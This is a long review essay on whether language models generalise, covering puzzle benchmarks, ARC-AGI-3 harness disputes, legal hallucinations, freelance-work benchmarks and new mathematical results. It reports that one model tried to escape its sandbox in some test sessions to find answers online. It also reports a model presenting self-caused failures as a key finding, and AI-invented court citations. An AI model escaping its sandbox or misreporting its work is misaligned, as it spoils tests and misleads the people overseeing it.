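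Shojaee and colleagues have since removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the collapse started at sizes where the solution needs fewer than 3,000 tokens. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models and found no answers cut off by the limit. Lawsen suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. This could explain an incomplete answer but not an illegal move.

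In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and giving it the current position before each request. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth without progress.

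Lawsen's second objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, but the original experiment counted every such case as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They point out that the models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that takes just 11 moves.

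Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take about 200 moves. It did worst on five pairs and a boat for three, a puzzle with very few solutions. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

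The third objection was that the models could solve the puzzle in another form. Lawsen asked several of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves. Lawsen acknowledges running only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the program is well known and probably in the training data, and they compare the request to using software in an exam on integration by hand. The comparison is fair if the aim is to test careful execution, but having the model write the program makes more sense for someone who needs the puzzle solved.

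A small, steady error rate is enough to produce the sharp collapse, and it is a simpler explanation than a barrier to reasoning. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will solve the five-disk puzzle in 73% of attempts, the seven-disk puzzle in 28%, the eight-disk puzzle in 8% and the ten-disk puzzle almost never.

This can't be the whole explanation, however. At a constant error rate, a model that typically goes wrong around move 40 would finish the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved it. Errors per move seem to become more frequent as the puzzle grows. Randomness in choosing tokens is not the main cause of these errors, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when Shojaee and colleagues switched the randomness off.

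The evidence still supports a narrower finding, that reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes when carrying out a long procedure by hand, even when they had been given the method and had plenty of room left for output. This is a real weakness, but models could make such mistakes even if they know the method, and it does not show that reasoning models can't generalise.

The drop in reasoning effort may also be less of a problem in current models. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive spatial puzzles like those websites use to keep out bots. GPT-6 Astra used 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens on the hardest quarter of the tasks as on the easiest, and Claude Fable 5.1 used twice as many. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and other weaker models used at most 7% more. These figures compare easy and hard tasks, so they do not rule out a drop on puzzles that are far too hard for a model to solve.

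### Small models with known training data

Researchers can be sure that a problem is new to a model if they train the model themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) used this approach to study chain of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. The researchers trained models from scratch in an artificial setting called DataAlchemy, then gave them problems that differed from the training data in task, length or format.

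Suppose a model learns to move every letter of a four-letter word one place along the alphabet, so that "cart" becomes "dbsu". A new task might be to reverse the word first, a new length might be a six-letter word, and a new format might put the instruction after the word. A pupil who understood the original exercise would find all of these easy. In the DataAlchemy experiments, step-by-step reasoning, which the paper calls a "brittle mirage", worked on problems like those in the training data and broke down outside that range.

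This is good evidence that a model can learn to write convincing reasoning steps without learning a method that transfers. It is much weaker evidence about frontier models, which are trained on a very wide range of tasks, lengths and formats and also receive extensive post-training. A change that is new to a small model may be a minor variation on something that appears many times in a frontier model's training data.

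Even small models sometimes succeed outside their training range. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained models on small problems, including the Tower of Hanoi, and gave them external memory or search tools. On a task that required following connections in a graph, models with a search tool handled graphs of 1,000 nodes, far larger than those in training, because they could look up each connection as needed without holding the whole graph at once. For problems of this kind, better tools may help more than a new theory of reasoning. Tests such as ARC-AGI create novelty differently, by giving large models puzzles with unstated rules.

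### Finding faults in simulated organisms

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, November 2026) tested large models on 60 simulated organisms invented for the study, so the problems were certain to be new to them. Each organism has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals and three measurable traits. The names are made up, and the connections between them are hidden. The researchers gave each organism one fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that was always on.

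The model had up to 31 experiments in which to raise, lower or block genes, switch on signals and observe the traits. It then had to name the fault before proposing a treatment. Seven models investigated every organism, which made 420 sessions. The table gives average scores for the 20 organisms of medium difficulty, with half credit for naming the right component but the wrong kind of fault:

| Model | Diagnosis score (%) | Health restored (%) |
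|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25 | 65 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20 | 90 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 10 |

With only 20 organisms, the margin of error is up to 24 points either way, but every model was better at treating organisms than diagnosing them. A treatment can succeed by changing a gene further down the chain, which compensates for the fault without removing it.

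Lack of evidence does not explain the wrong diagnoses. In 53 of the 60 organisms, the available experiments could identify the fault. Where an experiment could separate the true fault from a rival explanation, the models ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but only 30% of those sessions ended in a correct diagnosis. A given model was no more accurate when it ran more experiments. Models were right 71% of the time when they pushed the faulty component both up and down, compared with 4% when they pushed it in only one direction. Comparing the two results may help identify the fault, or models may test the right component more thoroughly when they already treat it as the likely fault.

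To find where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same records of past experiments. When the prompt listed two possible faults and the result to expect from each in every experiment, the models chose the correct fault 88% to 100% of the time. When the prompt listed only the faults, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%, and guessing would get 50%. The models could find and interpret the decisive result, but they struggled to work out what each fault would have caused.

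In a separate comparison, replacing the invented gene names with real human ones made no measurable difference, so unfamiliar names were not the difficulty. The failure does not look like simple recall either, since the wiring of each organism was new. Predicting the effect of a fault requires inferring hidden connections and following changes through a network with feedback, which would be hard for a person without a computer. A conventional program that knew the general form of the equations and tested every gene systematically scored only 10% on diagnosis.

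All seven models that Gogleva and colleagues tested have successors, and none was among the leading models of late 2026. The results still matter for anyone who uses AI in research. A laboratory that judged Claude Opus 4.6 only by whether its treatments worked would have given it a perfect score, even though its explanation of the disease was often wrong.

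## Puzzles and games with unstated rules

### Measuring how fast a system learns

Gogleva and colleagues told a model what to look for when they gave it a sick organism, but ARC-AGI test-takers have to infer the rules of each problem and, in the newest version, the goal as well. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first version in 2019 alongside *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a paper that defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, if two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, the one who needed less practice is more intelligent. The definition also makes a high level of skill weak evidence of intelligence, because enough training data can produce skill at almost any fixed task.

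An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must apply that rule to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid of one pair shows a blue square and a single red cell, and the second shows only a red square. In another pair, a blue line and a single yellow cell become a yellow line. Given a blue cross and a single green cell, the test-taker should draw a green cross. The puzzles require no language or facts, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that an object stays the same object when it moves. Each puzzle has its own rule, so test-takers can't rely on memorised answers.

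The best language model scores on the ARC-AGI benchmark rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first version, but its puzzles take more steps of reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the third version, reports that people take about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

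On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams in that year's competition had passed 85%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. Chen's entry is a purpose-built system rather than a commercial chatbot. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the limit for competition entries as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

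Some of the progress on these two versions may come from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not. In one of its tests, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. These are the correct color codes for ARC puzzles, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC.

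### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours, and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, so that the player can learn how the game works, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

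The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". To keep the games distinct, they checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar. Outside the easy opening levels, random play was supposed to win no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule, so the statement does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%.

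There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the competition. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below come from the semi-private games.

### Scoring by number of moves

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the score for each completed level as

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

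The human figure is the median among the players who finished the level. Suppose it is 12. A model that takes 16 actions scores (12/16)² = 0.56, and one that takes 24 scores 0.25. A model that needs only 10 would score 1.44, which the cap reduces to 1.15. (The equation in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but its text also gives 1.15 as the maximum.)

The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so if a model plays the first three levels as well as the median human and then gets stuck, it scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. The total score is the average over all games.

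Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time before each move, so the score measures how much experience of the game it needed, not how much computation it used. Squaring makes low scores hard to interpret. A total of 7.8% could come from a model that finishes every level with 3.6 times as many actions as a person, or from one that plays efficiently but rarely gets past the opening levels.

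*momom2's Shortform* objects that the scoring rule penalizes play slightly below the human level and hides play above it. The foundation first compared models with the second-best player on each level and capped the level score at 1. It has since partly met the objection by switching to the median, which ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says reduces the effect of one lucky human run. The cap still hides most superhuman play, which matters more now that some models regularly beat the median.

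### Scores from March to December 2026

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best official score was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. It then rose very quickly. The table gives scores in per cent on two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the adapter uses a company's own methods for preserving what its model has worked out.

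| Date | Model | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The December figures are from Faisal, and the September figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score cost about $18,800, or $340 per game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they finished it.

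### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI staff looked at the logs and traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion to the official harness. The model's low score, 7.8%, had looked like strong evidence of brittleness in July. The Algorithmic Bridge's commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called it "scandalous" for a model so good at programming, and OpenAI was also puzzled because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

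After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds only about 42 pictures. People take about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game called vc33, so the harness could drop the start of that level before a model reached the end.

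OpenAI changed two settings, both of which it already used in ChatGPT. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison is unsound because Claude's score is from the semi-private games, on which Sol had done worse than on the public ones.

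Other developers went further and let models write programs. Jeremy Berman gave them an ordinary coding environment, a command for making moves and a log of everything that had happened. With this setup, Claude Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the public games for $540, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026). The model wrote 269 programs as it played, including simulators of nine of the games.

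Zeng and colleagues built a more specialised harness called Schema. It has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against past moves and then plan inside the program. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the 25 public games were:

| Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3 |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3 |
| Berman's coding environment | 73.7 |
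| Schema | 95.4 |

The same model therefore scored seven times as high in the best harness as in the official one. The last two figures somewhat overstate the model's ability, because anyone can study the public games in advance, and because Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning effort to rerun the games on which Sol scored below 80 and kept the better result. In Berman's test, Sol tried to escape from its sandbox in 7 of 25 sessions to look for answers online. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the attempts show how a model with tools could spoil such a test.

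ARC Prize had expected harnesses to raise scores. It kept its own simple partly because a shared harness makes companies easier to compare, and partly because a developer who knows the games can build human insight into a harness, so that the score measures the developer's intelligence. To show this, the foundation published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also tested a Duke University harness that had been developed on three of the games. With that harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

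These are good reasons to exclude a harness like Schema from the official scores, but they don't apply to OpenAI's two settings, which contain no information about the games. Chollet accepted this distinction in a reply that The Decoder reports. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark and allowed general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now reports the standard and adapter results separately.

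### Memory or generalisation

GPT-6 Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort help to separate the two explanations:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so this may be chance, but lost memory would also explain it, because the harness carries the model's visible reply forward to the next move and discards its private reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the model has to do any working in its reply, so it can still use that working on the next move.

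With the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference to the score. Even with reasoning off, the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points. There must have been little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain presumably came from better handling of earlier moves.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives the harness too much credit for the result. The adapter held no rules, strategies or tools for the games, so it cannot have supplied the solutions. It only stopped the model from losing what it had already worked out.

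But memory does not account for all of the earlier failures. The best score on the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in nine months, although models still had to rely on their own notes. Newer models must therefore understand the games sooner or write more useful notes. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes were unusually precise. Astra invented a shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", to record the order of its planned moves. Claude Opus 4.6 still scored zero on one game when the Duke harness let it search its full history with code. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its memory restored, still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

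The July score of 7.8% therefore understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, and much of the shortfall disappeared with settings that OpenAI already had. The March models had a more basic difficulty, which went away as developers trained better models.

The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer, because people remember their own thoughts from one move to the next. Nobody has measured how well people play if they must forget their reasoning after every move and rely on notes. The coding environments instead favor the models, because the human testers had no computer to write programs on, or even a scratch pad.

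### What near-perfect scores leave untested

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% over 55 games, so it almost certainly finished them all. Missing only the last level of one six-level game would have lowered its score for that game by 29% and its total by about half a point. In the maximum-effort run, which scored 98.6%, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected efficiency to keep separating AI from people even after models could finish the games.

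This is strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat routines from their training data, because the games were private and the model had to discover both the rules and the goal without tools. The failures of the small DataAlchemy models on far milder changes were therefore a bad guide to how frontier models perform.

It is less certain how new the games were to Astra. ARC Prize bars companies from retaining the semi-private games but acknowledges that some leakage is possible because the games pass through the companies' systems. The fully private games avoid this risk. In the 2026 competition, where the winning systems can run offline, Tufa Labs took first place on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%.

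A developer could also train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style, as the foundation suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. Outsiders cannot check whether any developer has done this. Such a model would still have to learn the rules of each new game, but its training would help it predict what kinds of rules are likely, as experience helps people who play puzzle games. The human testers had not practiced this format, although many had presumably played video games.

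The games are also tidier than most real problems. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, nothing changes while the player thinks, and the game shows at once when a level is complete. A scientist has noisy measurements and no immediate signal of success. Players score on ARC-AGI-3 by winning and never have to explain the rules, so the benchmark could miss the failure that Gogleva and colleagues found, in which models restored an organism's health but misidentified the fault. The risk is smaller in the games because later levels are hard to win without understanding the earlier ones, but the score does not measure that understanding. ARC Prize notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and does not regard Astra as human-level general intelligence.

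The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. The foundation is also considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves. Models have already solved open mathematical problems, some of which may have required this kind of invention, but a mathematician had stated each problem precisely before the model began.

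## Evidence from courts, paid work and mathematics

Court records, freelance projects and published proofs show what happens when people rely on models outside tests, but they seldom give an error rate. For example, nobody knows how many court filings are written with AI. If courts found 400 filings with invented citations in three months, that would be one in 250 if people had used AI for 100,000 filings, and one in 25,000 if they had used it for 10 million. The reported cases are also a biased sample, because judges write about filings that went wrong and AI companies announce the problems their models solved.

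A single well-documented case can still settle some questions. An invented citation from a current product shows that models still invent citations, and a new theorem from a model shows that they can do more than repeat what people have already written.

### Invented citations in court

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, started a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations, most of them citations of cases that do not exist. It contained 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

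New cases seem to be getting rarer. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. He largely credits better models and tools, and newer models do fabricate fewer references in re-tests. But some of the fall may reflect delays in finding cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, about a third more than the database contained at the end of 2025. Charlotin evidently found many of those earlier cases late, and more may turn up from recent months too.

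The database leaves out fake citations unrelated to AI, although Charlotin includes some cases in which AI use was only alleged. A case is included only if someone noticed the error and a judge wrote about it. Coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to obtain. In Britain, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a report in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, reports Lee's view that these may be a small share of the total because many lower-court decisions remain unpublished.

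Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That is a reasonable view of the errors that reach a judge's written decision, but it is weak evidence of how often the tools err, since lawyers presumably catch some fabrications before filing and others go unnoticed.

Measuring a hallucination rate requires knowing how many questions were asked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Under Fan and colleagues' strict standard, the rate was about a third for two models from late 2025 that could search the web. Both figures apply to questions that researchers chose, and the products have since changed.

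ChatGPT made up police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, and New Mexico's highest court fined the lawyer who had used it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Invented testimony is harder to catch than a fake case because somebody has to check it against the trial record, whereas a search of a legal database will show that a case does not exist.

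### The prosecutor's missing precedent

In April 2024 police in England arrested a boy over an offence he had allegedly committed when he was 11. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided in October 2025 to charge him, and his solicitors asked for a review. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution and wrote up the reasons. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The written reasons referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a Court of Appeal decision from 2024.

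The CPS disclosed the document on 7 October, and the boy's lawyers discovered that the cited case did not exist. In a witness statement of 15 October, the prosecutor called the citation an error and said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The lawyers objected that the principles she had drawn from *R v J* were not in *R v JTB* either, and were wrong in law. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) gives these dates from the High Court's judgment.

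*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that it made no difference to the outcome. The boy's lawyers accepted that several of the principles were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected their criticisms of the others, so the prosecution could continue.

The court did not explain how the citation got into the document. According to a Guardian report cited by Bot Mutiny, it apparently came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. If so, the account of the law was defensible but its source was invented. A second prosecutor approved the document without catching the citation, which went unnoticed for more than five months, although looking up a case takes minutes. The CPS had already admitted in July that it had put AI-hallucinated cases before the High Court in an extradition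 appeal.

### Answers that vary from day to day

Most chatbot users have no opposing lawyer to check the answers they get. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in autumn 2026, staff annotated the answers to 22 questions by hand. They judged whether the answers were accurate, current, consistent over time, open about sources and uncertainty, and balanced on political subjects. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

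The chatbots were reliable on many questions, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the sensitive subjects. Some gave an old figure or policy as the current one. Several stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations, which could mislead someone about a benefit or a right. A few times, a chatbot contradicted its earlier answers, and one model stopped giving coherent answers.

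A person who asks a question only once cannot see this variation. Asking again would reveal some of it, but would not expose an outdated figure that the chatbot repeats every day. The variation may not come from the model, because search results and the product's software also change. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots err in general.

The harm an error does depends on whether the user notices it. In a 2026 study at Radboud University, people trusted fluent but wrong chatbots about as much as accurate ones. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in a different experiment, with 359 people, participants who consulted the AI followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. They were nearly three times as likely to reject bad advice as good advice. Even so, if a chatbot were wrong on 5% of questions, people like these would accept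 a false answer on about 4%.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, is the best-known test that uses real jobs to measure how well a model does unfamiliar work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes its 240 projects, such as a set of product animations or a musical arrangement, which freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. On average, clients paid about $600 per project and freelancers reported 29 hours of work. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

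| Model | Projects on which the AI's work was at least as good (%) |
|---|---|
| Best agent at the index's release, October 2025 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3 |

The figures up to Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last two rows come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On 240 projects, successes rose from 6 to about 99 in 13 months.

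Some of the improvement came from a better harness. In the first tests, an agent had one hour and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety later allowed up to 24 hours and installed more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticises each piece of work until the first agent has fixed it or the money runs out. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software and scored only about 4%, so the models themselves must have improved a great deal since then.

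The models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly on jobs that had taken professionals longer, so the amount of work in a job is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. Models finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

Judging the work is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on earlier models until it accepted about as much of their work as people did. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this, which AI judges do badly for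 the same reason that AI workers do.

Brand and Burnham expect models to become more useful in practice as their scores on the index rise, but point out that each brief contains everything the worker needs. Clients don't change their minds halfway through, and no company policy restricts the answer. If a model got a perfect score, people could delegate such projects to it and spend more of their own time planning and checking, but the score would not mean that the model could take over the whole job.

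### Six models at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, the research group that published Brand and Burnham's review, has tried to test more of the job by giving models tasks from its own work. In October 2026 its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

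Epoch graded the models' work against a list of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) regard that as a failure, because they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

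In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. This error resembles those of Gogleva and colleagues' models, which gathered useful evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but put so much into a chart that nothing in it was clear. The models did better at programming and data analysis.

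A second round in November included the successors of both leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

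A model can average 82% and still produce no acceptable work, because a client needs nearly everything to be right. In a hypothetical task with 20 requirements, a model that meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all 20 in about 2% of attempts. At 98% per requirement, it will meet all 20 in about 67% of attempts. The acceptance rate can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, which may be part of what happened on the Remote Labor Index.

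Epoch's scores also reflect one organisation's work more than office work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on a test of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology. Epoch had already dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, its scores will understate progress.

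### New results in mathematics

In the same year, models produced results that they cannot have copied from their training data. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points can have at most five such pairs, when they form a diamond made of two equilateral triangles. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, and the model proved that it can be larger than he thought. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

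By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about when polynomial formulas can be undone. You can undo y = 2x + 3 by calculating x = (y − 3)/2, but you cannot undo y = x², because 3 and −3 both give 9. The first formula's derivative is always 2, while the second's varies with x. For several formulas in several variables, the Jacobian determinant takes the derivative's place. The conjecture held that polynomials can undo the formulas whenever this determinant is a constant other than zero.

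To check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematician confirms that the determinant is constant and that two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample he discusses is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

On 4 December 2026 OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists count two shapes as the same if one can be stretched into the other without tearing. A stricter standard also requires the stretching to be smooth, with no creases or corners. The conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere by the looser standard also matches it by the stricter one. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it only by the looser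 standard. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In 2002–2003 Grigori Perelman proved the original Poincaré conjecture, which is a different question.

These models may well have combined known methods, as mathematicians usually do, but the results were new, and generations of specialists had not found them. That is much stronger evidence of generalisation than a good score on altered school problems. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other problems the models tried and failed to solve, so a list of solved problems cannot give a success rate, just as a list of bad court filings cannot give an error rate.

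### Does cheap checking explain the pattern?

A model family that settles famous problems and also produces a chart nobody can read needs some explanation. One proposal is that models do best where a mistake is cheap to detect and they can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 0.1% chance of producing a correct proof on each independent attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one in 5,000 attempts. A perfect checker would discard the incorrect proofs, so the public would see only the success.

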